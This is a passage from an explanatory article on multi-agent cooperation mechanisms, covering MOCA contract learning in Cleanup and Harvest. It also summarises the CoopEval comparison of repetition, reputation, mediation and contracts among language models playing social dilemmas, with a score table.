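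In larger games, the designer has to decide what contracts can cover. For Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, the researchers used contracts under which the other agents pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes. For Harvest, an agent pays the others when it takes an apple from a sparse patch. The agents negotiate only the amount, so the designer has to know in advance which behavior helps or harms the group, much as the designer of a debt has to choose a baseline.

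Learning to negotiate is difficult because agents can't tell whether a contract is good until they have learned how to play under it. The later journal version, by Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues (2024), *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, uses a training method called MOCA (multi-objective contract augmentation learning), in which agents first practise under many contracts and then learn which to propose and accept. In tests with two, four and eight agents in Cleanup and Harvest, groups with contracts generally received more total reward than selfish learners trained without them.

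These arrangements all rely on an enforcer that sees what the agents do and can move points between them. In these experiments, an agent could not break a contract it had signed. The fine of 1.5 in the example above deters a gain of 1 only if the defector has to pay it more than two thirds of the time, so weaker enforcement would soon make defection worthwhile.

### Mechanisms compared among language models

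None of these studies tests its method against a debt-keeping agent such as amTFT or the Reciprocator. Readers can't compare the published scores either, even in Coins. The MATE and DRIVE experiments replaced each coin immediately and ended each game after 150 steps, so coins came faster and games were shorter than in Lerer and Peysakhovich's version.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. It compares contracts with plain repetition, where players can rely only on their own responses to a partner's past actions. The players were six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older GPT-4o. The researchers described the rules in words and told each model to maximise its own points, without training it for these games.

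The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. Under repetition, they played the same partner again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record, which in one version included details of that partner's past opponents. Under mediation, a player could let a mediator decide for it according to a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone delegates. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed one and the group voted on which to use.

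In the scores below, 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column shows the average after the researchers simulated a population in which more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones:

| Mechanism | Average over all pairings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with details of past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
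| Reputation, without them | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best in the mixed population. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, and in the public goods game 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other players did. But the advantage over repetition almost disappeared after selection. Among capable partners, the threat of a private response worked nearly as well as a binding agreement, and repetition needs no mediator, enforcer or means of transferring points.

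In a Stag Hunt, where the players mainly need to coordinate, contracts were the only mechanism that left GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B unable to cooperate reliably. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. They also note that in many real situations people can't transfer what they value. For example, giving someone an object doesn't give them the owner's attachment to it.

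More information about the past did not increase cooperation. Showing two, three or four past rounds made little difference under repetition, and under reputation the models cooperated more when they saw fewer rounds. They even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. But a list of recent moves differs from a debt, because a defection drops out of a three-round history after three more rounds, and the model has to judge what the moves add up to. Tewolde and colleagues did not give any model a running balance, and they left games played over many steps, such as Coins, to future work.
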